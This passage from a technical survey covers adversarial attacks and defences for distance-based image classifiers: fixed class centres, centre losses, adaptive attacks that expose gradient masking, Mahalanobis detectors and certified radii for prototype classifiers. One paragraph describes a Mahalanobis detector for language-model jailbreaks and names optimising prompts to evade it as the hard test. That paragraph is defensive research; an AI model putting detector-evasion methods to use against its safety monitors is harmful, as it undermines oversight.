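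Refusing distant inputs doesn't protect an image that starts close to the data, because the attacker only has to move it from one accepted region to another. The L-BFGS tests on the deep-RBF network show that it may not protect an image that starts far away either. Habib Zadeh and colleagues also started the attack from 200 images of grey noise, which lie at an ℓ2 distance of about 14 from any black-and-white digit. At the 98% threshold, an average change of about 1.1 made the network accept the noise as a chosen digit, or about 2.5 if the network had been trained with noise. Softmax networks needed changes of only 0.5 and 0.3, so the distance layer helped. But an RBF unit on the pixels would hardly have responded to a change of 1.1, because the image would still have been about 13 away from the nearest digit.

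## Fixed class centres and the attacks built for them

Attackers fooled OpenMax and face recognition systems by steering an image's features to the centre or template of a wrong class. One response is to place the centres so far apart that a small change to the image cannot move its features from one to another. Designers can calculate the best positions before training, rather than drawing class patterns by hand as LeNet-5's designers did, and then train the feature extractor to map images to them. The best-known design seemed to make a CIFAR-10 classifier partly robust without adversarial training, but an attack aimed directly at the centres cut its accuracy to almost zero.

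### Centres as far apart as possible

Pang, Du and Zhu (2018), in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, began with an idealised case. The feature vectors of each class form a Gaussian cloud around the class's centre, and all the clouds have the same covariance matrix. After a suitable rescaling, the Mahalanobis distance becomes the ordinary distance, and the best boundary between two equally common classes lies halfway between their centres. If the centres are a distance Δ apart, the average distance from a point to that boundary is

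√(2/π)·exp(−Δ²/8) + (Δ/2)(1 − 2Φ(−Δ/2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At Δ = 5 this is 2.504, so for well-separated clouds it is practically Δ/2.

An attacker can pick the easiest pair of classes, so the closest pair of centres sets the robustness of the whole classifier. The centres also need a fixed length, or a designer could improve the result forever by moving them outwards. For L centres with squared length C, the largest possible value of the smallest distance is

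√(2LC/(L − 1))

The centres reach this maximum only when every two of them have the inner product −C/(L − 1), which fixes their arrangement apart from rotations and reflections. The name "Max-Mahalanobis" refers to it.

For three classes, the construction starts with vectors of length 1, whose inner products must all be −1/2:

1. Put the first centre at (1, 0).
2. The second centre needs a first coordinate of −1/2 to get the right inner product with the first. Its second coordinate must then be √(1 − 1/4) ≈ 0.87 to make its length 1.
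3. The third centre also needs a first coordinate of −1/2. Its inner product with the second centre is 1/4 plus 0.87 times its own second coordinate, which must therefore be −0.87.
4. Multiply everything by √C. With C = 100, the centres are (10, 0), (−5, 8.7) and (−5, −8.7).

Three class centres at distance 10 from the origin, spread as far apart as possible, form an equilateral triangle with sides of 17.3. Four centres form a regular tetrahedron. Ten centres need at least nine feature dimensions, and any two of them are 14.9 apart. Ordinary softmax networks tend towards the same arrangement during training, a phenomenon called neural collapse.

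The theorem concerns distances between feature vectors. Pang and colleagues expected the benefit to carry over to images but did not prove it. The scale of the features is also arbitrary, since multiplying every centre and feature vector by ten makes the margin in feature space ten times larger without changing any of the network's decisions.

### The 2018 version

The first design used these centres with softmax. The probability of class k is proportional to exp(−½‖f(x) − μₖ‖²), and training adjusts only the feature extractor, using cross-entropy loss. Because all the centres have the same length, this is equivalent to a linear layer with weights μₖ and no offsets. Linear discriminant analysis, the classical method in the title, estimates the centres from the data instead of fixing them in advance.

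With C = 100 and a 32-layer residual network, the error rate on CIFAR-10 was 8.04%, compared with 7.13% for an ordinary softmax layer. The robustness figures looked unusually high. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under iterated FGSM, with pixel values in a range of width 1. The targeted version pushes each image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

| Network and attack | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.12 | ε = 0.20 |
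|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, untargeted | 5.5% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Fixed centres, untargeted | 91.2% | 90.1% | 89.7% |
| Fixed centres, targeted | 70.0% | 42.5% | 31.2% |

The last two rows cannot both measure robustness. Any image on which a targeted attack succeeds is misclassified, so an untargeted attack with the same budget should be able to succeed on it too. At ε = 0.20 the targeted attack succeeded on about 69% of the images and the untargeted one on about 10%, so the untargeted attack must have missed adversarial examples that existed. The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the network on nearly every image, with an average change of 2.80 grey levels out of 255, compared with 0.67 for softmax. The difference is real but small next to the 51 grey levels that ε = 0.20 allows.

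### The 2019 centre loss

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, kept the centres but dropped softmax from training. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss is

½‖f(x) − μ_y‖²

where μ_y is the preset centre of the correct class. The nearest centre wins at test time. As with the fixed prototypes of *Radial Prediction Layers*, the loss needs no second term to push the classes apart.

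In 2018, Schmidt and other researchers showed that learning a robust classifier can take far more data than learning an accurate one. Pang and colleagues had no more images, so they tried to use this loss to pack the features of the existing images more densely, reasoning that a classifier is more reliable where it has many training points nearby. They define the density at a feature vector as the number of training points in a small region around it, divided by the region's volume.

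Softmax works against dense packing because its loss depends only on differences between logits. In the earlier example, class A is centred at (0, 0) and class B at (4, 0). If an image of class A has features on its own centre, the squared distances are 0 and 16, and the cross-entropy is about 10⁻⁷. If its features are at (−10, 0), the squared distances are 100 and 196, and the cross-entropy is about 10⁻⁴². Softmax training therefore rewards the network for moving features away from their own centre, as long as they also move away from B. For the same move, the centre loss rises from 0 to 50.

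Images with the same centre loss ℓ have features on a sphere of radius √(2ℓ) around their class centre. In d dimensions, the surface of that sphere is proportional to ℓ^((d−1)/2), so the density of training points rises steeply as the loss falls. In ten dimensions, halving the radius shrinks the surface by a factor of 512. Pang and colleagues add that under softmax the relevant training points are those that share both a correct class and a highest-scoring wrong class. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, or about 1,300 per class but an average of only one or two for each such pair of classes.

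High feature density does not guarantee robustness. Shrinking all features and centres by a factor of ten in d dimensions multiplies the density by 10ᵈ without changing any decision. The densely packed points are also features of training images, and the loss does not control where the extractor maps images that differ slightly from these. Su and colleagues found very tight clusters in ordinary networks, yet PGD moved every training image into a wrong cluster.

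The table gives the accuracies that Pang and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10, using 50 steps of PGD. The adversarial training used ten steps of untargeted PGD at 8/255.

| Training | Clean | 8/255, targeted | 8/255, untargeted | 16/255, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 92.9% | at most 1% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| 2018 version | 92.4% | at most 1% | 9.7% | 5.5% |
| Centre loss, random centres | 92.3% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 11.6% |
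| Centre loss, spaced centres | 92.7% | 26.6% | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| Adversarial, softmax | 80.9% | 69.4% | 53.9% | 21.5% |
| Adversarial, centre loss | 81.8% | 70.1% | 55.0% | 27.7% |

The second row shows that most of the robustness reported in 2018 disappears under a better attack. The design that kept 91.2% accuracy at ε = 0.04 (about 10/255) fell to 1% or less at a smaller perturbation budget.

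Two other results in the same paper should have cast doubt on the 24.8%. The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the centre-loss network with an average ℓ2 change of 0.17, against 0.07 for softmax and 0.73 for centre loss with adversarial training. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 0.17 is less than one grey level per pixel value, while the PGD test allowed eight. The black-box attack SPSA also grew stronger as it averaged over more random patterns, cutting accuracy to 57% with 128 patterns, 41% with 4,096 and 37% with 8,192. Pang and colleagues took this as a sign that SPSA was converging to the white-box figure, and so that there was no masking, but the trend is equally consistent with both attacks being too weak.

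### The attack of 2020

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen published defences and described each attack they tried, including the ones that failed. They chose the centre loss to represent defences that replace softmax cross-entropy with another training loss. Whenever a defence does this, they first hypothesise that cross-entropy will no longer be a good loss for attacking the network.

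They began by looking at the logits, which here are minus the distances to the centres. The largest was usually close to 0 and the others close to −200, which is very unusual for a classifier. (They write the logit as the plain distance, but −200 fits the squared distance, since ten centres of length 10 are 14.9 apart and 14.9² is 222.) An older defence, distillation, had produced similar logits, and dividing them by a large constant had been enough to break it. Here the same division lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%.

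They concluded that the attack needed a loss that matched the way the classifier decides. The classifier picks the nearest centre, so the attack minimises

‖f(x′) − μₜ‖²

for a wrong class t. They repeated it for every wrong class and counted an image as robust only if all the attempts failed. At ε = 0.031, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

Tramèr and colleagues say the 2019 paper did not analyse adaptive attacks, which is not quite fair. Its appendix gives several attack objectives, and the targeted one is the same squared distance, up to a factor of ½. The two attacks probably differ in how many target classes they try. If the earlier attack tried one wrong class per image, as targeted attacks usually do, its failure rate per target was 26.6%. Nine independent attempts at that rate would all fail on fewer than one image in 100,000. Real attempts on the same image are not independent, but trying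 every class clearly matters.

The untargeted objective in the appendix has a different flaw. It maximises ½‖f(x′) − μ_y‖², half the squared distance to the correct centre, which can be large even when the attack has failed. In the three-class example, suppose the correct centre is (10, 0) and the attack moves the features from there to (20, 0). The squared distance to the correct centre grows from 0 to 100, but the squared distance to each of the other two centres is 700, so the network still classifies the input correctly. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, because even a perfect optimiser could maximise it without fooling the network.

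They contacted the designers of all thirteen defences before publishing. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

### Why cross-entropy gives no gradient

For logits zⱼ and softmax probabilities pⱼ, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pⱼ∇zⱼ

where y is the correct class and the sum runs over the wrong classes. Put in the numbers from the centre-loss network, with z_y = 0 and nine wrong classes at −200. Each wrong class has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds every one of these probabilities to exactly 0. The probability of the correct class is then exactly 1, and p_y − 1 is exactly 0. Both parts of the gradient vanish, the sign of zero is zero, and PGD does not move.

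PGD fails here only because of rounding, since the attack uses just the sign of the gradient and not its size. 64-bit arithmetic can represent 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷, so the terms for the wrong classes would not round to zero.

The feature vector has to travel a long way before cross-entropy becomes useful. If it moves a distance t from the correct centre straight towards a wrong one, the gap between the two logits is

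222 − 29.8t

A wrong class's probability rounds to zero until the gap falls below about 103, at t ≈ 4.0. The boundary is at t ≈ 7.5, so the attacker gets no gradient signal until the features are more than halfway there. A random starting point may move some images that far, which could explain why PGD worked on part of the test set.

Dividing the logits by a constant restores the gradient but may not give it a good direction. With respect to the features, the gradient is proportional to

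Σ pⱼμⱼ − μ_y

where the sum now runs over all classes. At the correct centre, the wrong classes all have the same probability. The centres add up to zero, so this expression points from μ_y straight towards the origin, where all ten classes tie. The origin is a distance of 10 away, whereas the boundary with any single wrong class is only 7.5 away. An attack that heads for one wrong centre takes the shorter route. This is probably part of the reason why rescaling gained only six points and the targeted distance loss gained nearly all the rest.

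### With adversarial training

Croce and Hein tested the centre loss with and without adversarial training. They also ran PGD with several losses, keeping all other settings the same. In the table, the "logit difference" is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one. The "logit ratio" is the second loss in AutoAttack. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first three rows use 100 steps of PGD with momentum and five restarts.

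| Attack | Centre loss | Centre loss, adversarial training | Softmax, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.7% | 56.0% | 44.8% |
| Logit difference | 0.5% | 44.4% | 45.8% |
| Logit ratio | 0.6% | 44.9% | 46.3% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0% | 43.5% | 44.0% |

Without adversarial training, this 110-layer network's accuracy under attack fell from the 31.4% that Pang and colleagues had reported to 0%. With adversarial training, it fell from the reported 55.0% to 43.5%, which is about what adversarial training achieves by itself.

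Cross-entropy is the strongest of the three PGD losses against the softmax network and by far the weakest against the centre-loss networks. If every model were attacked with cross-entropy, the adversarially trained centre-loss network would be 11 points ahead of the softmax one, but the better attacks make them equal. The softmax network is a WideResNet-34-10 and the centre-loss network is a much smaller ResNet-32, so the centre loss may have helped a little. The 2019 paper compared networks of the same size and found a lead of 1.1 points at this budget, which is too small to remain after the 11.5-point drop under AutoAttack.

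Using distances between features may still improve adversarial training. Mao et al. added metric learning, which works directly on the distances between feature vectors, to the adversarial training of a WideResNet-34-10, and the network reached 47.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. The same architecture reached 44.0% with standard adversarial training. Other details of the training could account for some of the 3.4-point difference.

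The same tests also answer the open question about the RBF blocks that Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues put inside a convolutional network. The published accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 was 64.25%. When Croce and Hein retrained the network from the official code, its accuracy was 20–24% under PGD on cross-entropy and 0.00% under both PGD on the logit difference and Square Attack. The local units in those blocks had protected the network only from attacks that used the wrong loss.

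### Binary code words

The 2020 study also covers a related defence, which Verma and Swami published in 2019. It gives each class a code word of zeros and ones, like LeNet-5's patterns. Several networks each learn to predict one digit of the code, and the defence chooses the class whose code word is nearest to their combined predictions. Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5.

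The second figure could not have come from a proper attack, because at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every pixel of every image to the same mid-grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to the code, which squeezed each output between 0 and 1, took a logarithm, applied softmax and then took another logarithm for the cross-entropy. They removed the squeezing and the first logarithm and attacked the logit difference, which cut accuracy at ε = 0.031 to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class, restarting five times and accepting any successful intermediate image brought accuracy below 5%.

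### The prototype conformity loss

Learned prototypes did no better than preset ones. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, blamed adversarial examples on classes that lie too close together in feature space. Their prototype conformity loss is

‖f(x) − w_y‖ − (1/(K − 1)) Σ (‖f(x) − wⱼ‖ + ‖w_y − wⱼ‖)

Here w_y is the learned prototype of the correct class, K is the number of classes, and the sum runs over the wrong ones. The first term pulls features towards their own prototype. The others push them away from the wrong prototypes and push the prototypes apart. Mustafa and colleagues added this loss to cross-entropy at several depths of the network, through small side branches. On CIFAR-10, using it at one late layer gave 13.6% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.03, and using it at three layers gave 27.2%. Clean accuracy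 was 90.5%. The final network classified about equally well with softmax or the nearest prototype.

Adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD to 46.7% and clean accuracy to 91.9%. The gain in clean accuracy is unusual. In most studies adversarial training lowers it by several points, and the ResNet-18 of Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues lost more than ten. The gain suggests that the training attack was not finding difficult examples.

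Mustafa and colleagues' network passed the usual checks for gradient masking, including a comparison with black-box attacks. They also attacked the full training loss, with access to the prototypes, and accuracy hardly changed (27.1%). AutoAttack nevertheless reduced the released network's accuracy to 0.28%, from a reported 32.3%.

The checks missed the problem because the attacks behind them were all weak. PGD took ten steps of ε/10 each, so an attack starting from the clean image could reach the edge of the budget only if it never changed direction. The black-box attack used images made for a different network, a VGG-19. When Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy, changing only the step size from ε/10 to 2ε lowered accuracy from 17.0% to 4.4%.

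### Mahalanobis detectors

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, left the classifier alone and used distances to decide which inputs to distrust. Their method works on any trained softmax network. It computes the average feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. The confidence score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

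M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Classifying by this distance gave about the same accuracy as softmax. Two additions improved the detector. The first computes a score at every layer and combines them using weights learned from validation examples. The second moves the input one small gradient-sign step in the direction that raises the score, then scores the result.

The additions greatly improved the detection of unfamiliar images. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, and set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the detector rejected 54.5% of the house-number photographs from SVHN using the basic score, 92.3% with the input step, 91.5% with the combined layers and 96.4% with both. A baseline that uses the largest softmax probability rejected 32.5%.

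At the same acceptance rate, the detector caught 95.8% of adversarial examples made with the Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier method. These attacks targeted only the classifier, so the 95.8% applies when the attacker does not know the detector exists. Neither the study by Tramèr and colleagues nor AutoAttack's comparison included this detector, so there is no re-measured figure for comparison.

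There are good reasons to expect a much lower one. The score is a smooth function of the image, so an attacker can follow its gradient. The method's own input step does this by applying FGSM to the detector to make an image look more typical. An attacker can take many such steps towards the average of a wrong class.

The closest published test attacked a different defence, by Li and colleagues, which combines a detector with a classifier built on the features of a VGG network. On CIFAR-10, a plain attack on the classifier got past the detector about 90% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues then copied the features of a real image from another class, as Sabour and colleagues had done, and fooled both the classifier and the detector on every image. Copying features is harder when the detector uses every layer, but nobody has shown that this is enough to stop the attack.

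*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) still uses a Mahalanobis detector, applying it to language models to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The detector flags a prompt if the model's internal activations lie too far from those of legitimate prompts, both harmless and harmful. It clearly separated the paper's own adversarial prompts from legitimate ones and also worked on other kinds of jailbreak. As with the image detector, the hard test is prompts optimised to lower the Mahalanobis distance as well as to get past the safety training.

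### What a test of a distance rule needs

The attack loss has to follow the decision. For a nearest-centre rule, a natural choice is

‖f(x′) − μ_y‖² − ‖f(x′) − μₜ‖²

which is positive exactly when the wrong centre μₜ is nearer than the correct one. Its gradient with respect to the features never fades, for the same reason as in Han and Rubinstein's ratio attack. The attack should target every wrong class, or at least the nearest few when there are hundreds. If the class has several prototypes, each of them is a possible target.

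Checking the raw scores before running any attack also helps, because logits of 0 and −200 are easy to spot, as is a gradient full of exact zeros. Croce and Hein found such a gradient in a CIFAR-10 network that does not use distances. The network kept 79% accuracy under cross-entropy attacks but only 40% under AutoAttack.

A gradient-free attack is good at detecting gradient masking but poor at measuring robust accuracy. Square Attack reduced the centre-loss network's accuracy to 35.8%, while the cross-entropy version of PGD in AutoAttack reduced it only to 89.5%. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one by more than 50 points is clear evidence of masking. But Square Attack's 35.8% was close to the network's reported accuracy of 31.4%, and its 33.9% on the prototype conformity network was close to the reported 32.3%. This agreement between unrelated attacks was misleading, because the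 true robust accuracy of both networks was about zero.

When a defence includes adversarial training, the fair baseline is the same network with softmax and the same training, with each model tested against the attack that lowers its accuracy most. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used during training often failed to find adversarial examples.

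AutoAttack would have exposed the weakness of both centre-based classifiers immediately, since three of its four attacks do not use cross-entropy. It cannot test a detector or a rejection threshold, though, because it only searches for misclassified images. An attack on those defences must find an image that is both misclassified and accepted.

No attack can prove that a classifier is robust, but Mustafa and colleagues stated a condition that would guarantee it. If λ is the farthest that a feature vector can move when the image changes within the attack's budget, classes separated by more than 2λ are safe. They did not give a value of λ for any network.

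## Prototype classifiers with a provable margin

The λ in Mustafa and colleagues' condition is hard to find for a deep network. A classifier that compares the image itself with its prototypes has no feature extractor, so a change of length r to the image moves the point being compared by exactly r. Two distances are enough to calculate its certified radius.

### Half the difference between two distances

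Take an image x that a nearest-prototype classifier gets right. Let d₊ be the distance to w₊, the nearest prototype of the correct class, and d₋ the distance to w₋, the nearest prototype of any other class. An attacker now changes the image by an amount of length r. By the triangle inequality, the new image is at most d₊ + r away from w₊ and at least d₋ − r away from every wrong prototype. The label cannot change as long as d₊ + r < d₋ − r, which means

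r < (d₋ − d₊)/2

If d₊ = 3 and d₋ = 5, the certified radius is 1. The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it holds for any norm, as long as the classifier and the attacker's budget use the same norm.

Koby Crammer and other researchers introduced this quantity in 2002, before the study of adversarial examples in deep networks began. They called it the hypothesis margin, meaning how far every prototype could move without changing the label of x. Moving the prototypes by r changes their distances to x by at most r, just as moving x by r does.

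### The exact distance to the boundary

With Euclidean distance, the boundary between two prototypes is flat, and its distance from x has an exact formula. After a change δ, the gap between the two squared distances is

‖x + δ − w₋‖² − ‖x + δ − w₊‖² = d₋² − d₊² − 2δ·(w₋ − w₊)

The attacker closes this gap fastest by moving in the direction from w₊ to w₋, where each unit of length reduces it by 2‖w₊ − w₋‖. The boundary therefore lies at a distance of

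(d₋² − d₊²) / (2‖w₊ − w₋‖)

If the prototypes in the example are 7 apart, the exact distance is 16/14, or about 1.14, compared with 1 from the simpler bound. The exact distance equals the simpler bound multiplied by (d₊ + d₋)/‖w₊ − w₋‖. By the triangle inequality, this factor is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when the image lies on the line segment between the two prototypes.

Real images are rarely on that line. Suppose the writer of the digit adds a flourish that moves the image by 6 at right angles to the line joining the prototypes. The distances grow to √45 ≈ 6.71 and √61 ≈ 7.81, so the simpler bound, half their difference, falls to 0.55. The boundary is still 1.14 away, because the flourish moves the image parallel to it. Handwritten digits differ from any prototype in many ways like this, so the simpler bound is usually far too low.

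When a classifier has many prototypes, the calculation has to cover every wrong one, because the nearest boundary may not belong to the nearest wrong prototype. For example, a wrong prototype at distance 5.2 from the input and 8.2 from w₊ has its boundary at distance 1.10, while the one at distance 5 has its boundary at 1.14. An attacker who crosses one of these boundaries may also land near another prototype of the correct class, which leaves the label unchanged. With several prototypes per class, the formula therefore gives a safe lower limit on the radius, and finding the exact radius requires solving a small optimisation problem.

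For an ℓ∞ budget, the denominator uses the sum of absolute differences ‖w₊ − w₋‖₁ instead of the Euclidean length. In the earlier example of two centres that differ by 1 at 100 pixels, the gap between the squared distances is 20, so the radius is 20/200 = 0.10. The radius is larger when pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. The 40 pixels that already match the wrong centre are then at a limit and cannot move past it, so the attacker can use only the other 60 and the radius is 20/120, or about 0.17.

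### Learning vector quantization

Learning vector quantization (LVQ), which the Finnish researcher Teuvo Kohonen developed, is the standard way to train prototypes directly in the input space. In its basic form, each training image pulls the nearest prototype closer if the labels match and pushes it away if they do not. Sato and Yamada replaced this rule in the mid-1990s with a loss that gradient descent can minimise:

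(d₊ − d₋) / (d₊ + d₋)

The method is generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ). Its loss lies between −1 and 1 and is negative exactly when the classifier is right. If an input is at distance 3 from the nearest prototype of its own class and 5 from the nearest prototype of any other class, the loss is −0.25. Lowering the loss widens the difference between these distances relative to their sum, so training for accuracy also tends to enlarge the certified radius.

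In *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020) proved a general form of the half-difference bound and measured it on images. For comparison, they trained prototypes with softmax and cross-entropy. The table gives their results for ℓ∞ budgets.

| Data, budget and training loss | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Certified |
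|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3, GLVQ | 96.3% | 83.6% | 79.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3, softmax | 98.3% | 0.0% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, GLVQ | 40.7% | 20.5% | 20.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, softmax | 45.3% | 1.0% | – |

For GLVQ with ℓ∞ distances, the certified accuracy is close to the accuracy under PGD, so there is little doubt about the true robust accuracy. The softmax versions were slightly more accurate on clean images. They also classify by distance to prototypes, but they had almost no robustness because their prototypes were placed differently.

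The CIFAR-10 figures show the limits of comparing raw pixels. For comparison, Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann quote a neural network trained with interval bounds, which had 49.5% clean and 32.0% guaranteed accuracy at the same budget. It also beat GLVQ on MNIST, with 92.0% guaranteed accuracy.

With ℓ2 distances, GLVQ had a certified accuracy of 34.4% on MNIST at a radius of 1.58. Replacing each prototype with a flat 12-dimensional surface, so that one prototype can cover several slants or thicknesses of a digit, raised this to 44.7%. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, reached 69.0% in a version that used 100 copies. Its guarantee holds only with high probability, and it is slow. One version took 15 seconds to certify a single CIFAR-10 image, and GLVQ certified the whole test set in the same time.

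The same bound also implies that if the classifier rejects every input whose hypothesis margin is below ε, an attacker who can perturb an input by at most ε cannot get a changed label accepted. At ε = 0.3, this rule rejected about 20% of the clean MNIST images. The rule rejects ambiguous inputs, so it may still accept strange inputs far from every prototype.

The guarantee holds only for the distance that the classifier uses. Some versions of LVQ learn a matrix Q and measure ‖Q(x − w)‖, as in a Mahalanobis distance. If Q stretches one direction tenfold, a change of Euclidean length 0.1 in that direction has length 1 in the learned distance, which is enough to reach the edge of a certified radius of 1. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann give this as the reason such classifiers can look fragile in standard tests.

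### Exact radii and better training

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, replaced the half-difference bound with one based on the exact distance to the boundary. They proved that the new bound is never worse, and it also takes the limits on pixel values into account. They could compute it quickly enough to use in training. Their loss raises the average certified radius over the training images but caps each image's contribution, so that a few easy images with very large margins cannot make up for many with small ones.

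On MNIST, the average ℓ2 radius of their classifier was 0.39 according to the half-difference bound and 1.99 when they computed it exactly. The example with the flourish shows how the simpler bound can be so far below the exact radius. For the GLVQ classifier from 2020, exact computation raised the provable accuracy at a radius of 1.58 from 34.4% to 67.1%, with no change to the classifier.

| Classifier on MNIST pixels | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 radius 1.5 | ℓ2 radius 1.58 | ℓ2 radius 2 |
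|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest training image | 96.9% | 52.1% | 47.3% | 23.7% |
| GLVQ | 95.8% | 69.7% | 67.1% | 53.5% |
| Voráček and Hein's prototypes | 97.3% | 75.5% | 73.0% | 56.1% |

These are exact robust accuracies, so no attack can lower them. The first row shows that comparing distances does not by itself produce a wide margin, because a classifier that keeps all 60,000 training images has a smaller margin than one with well-placed prototypes.

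A single classifier can also have guarantees in several norms at once. On MNIST, Voráček and Hein's prototypes were guaranteed to classify 85.8% of images correctly whichever of three budgets the attacker chose: 1 in ℓ1 (the sum of absolute changes), 0.3 in ℓ2 or 0.1 in ℓ∞. The guaranteed accuracy of a neural network trained for this purpose was 79.2%. The prototypes were much weaker than networks against large ℓ∞ changes. At a budget of 0.3, the ℓ∞ version had 78.7% guaranteed accuracy, compared with about 93% for the best networks.

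On CIFAR-10, prototypes on the pixels reached only 49.2% clean accuracy, and 41.9% was provable at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

### Distances in a perceptual space

Voráček and Hein tried to avoid this limit by changing the distance to LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares two images by running both through a fixed, pretrained network. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. LPIPS takes the features at several layers, scales the feature vector at each position to length 1, and measures the Euclidean distance between the two sets of scaled features. It matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do.

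LPIPS is a Euclidean distance in feature space, so the same formulas apply there. The prototypes become points in that space, and the certificate covers every image within a certain perceptual distance of the original. Real feature vectors have fixed lengths and no negative entries, and Voráček and Hein enlarged the certified radii considerably by ruling out attacks that would need vectors without these properties.

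The perceptual version had 80.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.2% for the pixel version. It had 40.5% certified accuracy against perceptual changes and 70.3% accuracy under an attack made for this distance, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. In Voráček and Hein's comparison, a ResNet-50 trained by the method of *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which applies adversarial training to perceptual changes, had 71.6% clean accuracy and 9.8% under attack.

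The guarantee does not carry over to the usual limits on pixel changes. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the same prototype classifier kept 49% accuracy at 1/255, 23% at 2/255, 2% at 4/255 and none at 8/255. This is probably because LPIPS itself relies on an ordinary network, which can amplify small changes. *Towards Adversarially Robust Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) shows that tiny ℓ∞ changes can produce a large LPIPS distance. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) built attacks on LPIPS that also fooled other similarity measures.

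An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can therefore leave the certified region with a change that people barely notice. The certificate is still correct, but its value depends on how well LPIPS measures what people notice. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* argues that LPIPS closely approximates the set of imperceptible changes, but the attacks on LPIPS are evidence that this approximation fails for changes chosen by an attacker.

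### An RBF network with a guarantee

The classifiers described so far depend only on the nearest prototypes. An RBF network adds up the responses of all its units, and its weights can be any size, so a distant centre with a large weight can contribute more than a near one. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, constrain the weights so that they can be interpreted as probabilities, and derive a certified radius for the resulting classifier.

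Their network has a set of components, which are centres that no class owns. The network detects component k in an image with probability

dₖ(x) = exp(−‖x − wₖ‖/σₖ)

where σₖ sets the width. Each class c gives component k a share bₖ of its attention, with the shares adding up to 1, and a probability rₖ that the component should be present. The score of the class is the probability that presence and absence turn out as the class requires:

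p(x) = Σₖ bₖ [rₖdₖ(x) + (1 − rₖ)(1 − dₖ(x))]

Suppose the class "seven" gives a share of 0.6 to a corner at the top right, which must be present, and 0.4 to a closed loop, which must be absent. If the network detects the corner with probability 0.9 and the loop with probability 0.2, the score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.86. On MNIST, counting absence as evidence raised the accuracy of a version with 20 components from 77.3% to 87.4%. An ordinary RBF network with free weights reached 92.2%, so the constraints reduced accuracy somewhat.

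The robustness bound starts from the fact that an image change of length r changes every distance by at most r. Each detection probability can therefore rise or fall by a factor of at most exp(r/σ), where σ is the smallest width. If all components must be present, the correct class keeps the highest score as long as

r < (σ/2) · ln(p_y / p_c)

for every wrong class c, where p_y is the score of the correct class. With one component per class and distances of 3 and 5, the logarithm is 2/σ and the radius is 1. This is the half-difference bound again, now extended to a sum of RBF units.

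The usual Gaussian units, which use squared distances, need a further approximation. For the same two distances, the formula from the 2024 paper gives a radius of 0.67. Because the formula also includes the distance to the farthest component, adding a third component at distance 10 lowers the radius to about 0.38, even if that component barely affects either score.

The table gives MNIST accuracy at each ℓ2 budget, with accuracy under AutoAttack on the left and certified accuracy on the right. The first, second and fourth rows use plain distances.

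| Classifier | Clean | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 | Budget 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ, two prototypes per class | 79.5% | 70.2% / 56.4% | 58.8% / 32.4% | 44.1% / 14.7% |
| Component network, trained for robustness | 83.7% | 73.5% / 60.0% | 61.3% / 35.0% | 45.0% / 13.0% |
| The same with squared distances | 87.8% | 77.4% / 50.6% | 62.8% / 15.2% | 45.3% / 0.2% |
| GLVQ with flat surfaces as prototypes | 92.9% | 87.6% / 81.5% | 79.7% / 63.2% | 66.2% / 37.3% |
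| Component network with flat surfaces, squared distances | 95.9% | 91.9% / 0.0% | 84.5% / 0.0% | 68.5% / 0.0% |

Certified accuracy falls much faster than accuracy under attack as the budget grows. At a budget of 1.58, the component network trained for robustness kept 45.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 13.0% is provable. In the last row, the network with the best accuracy under attack has no guarantee.

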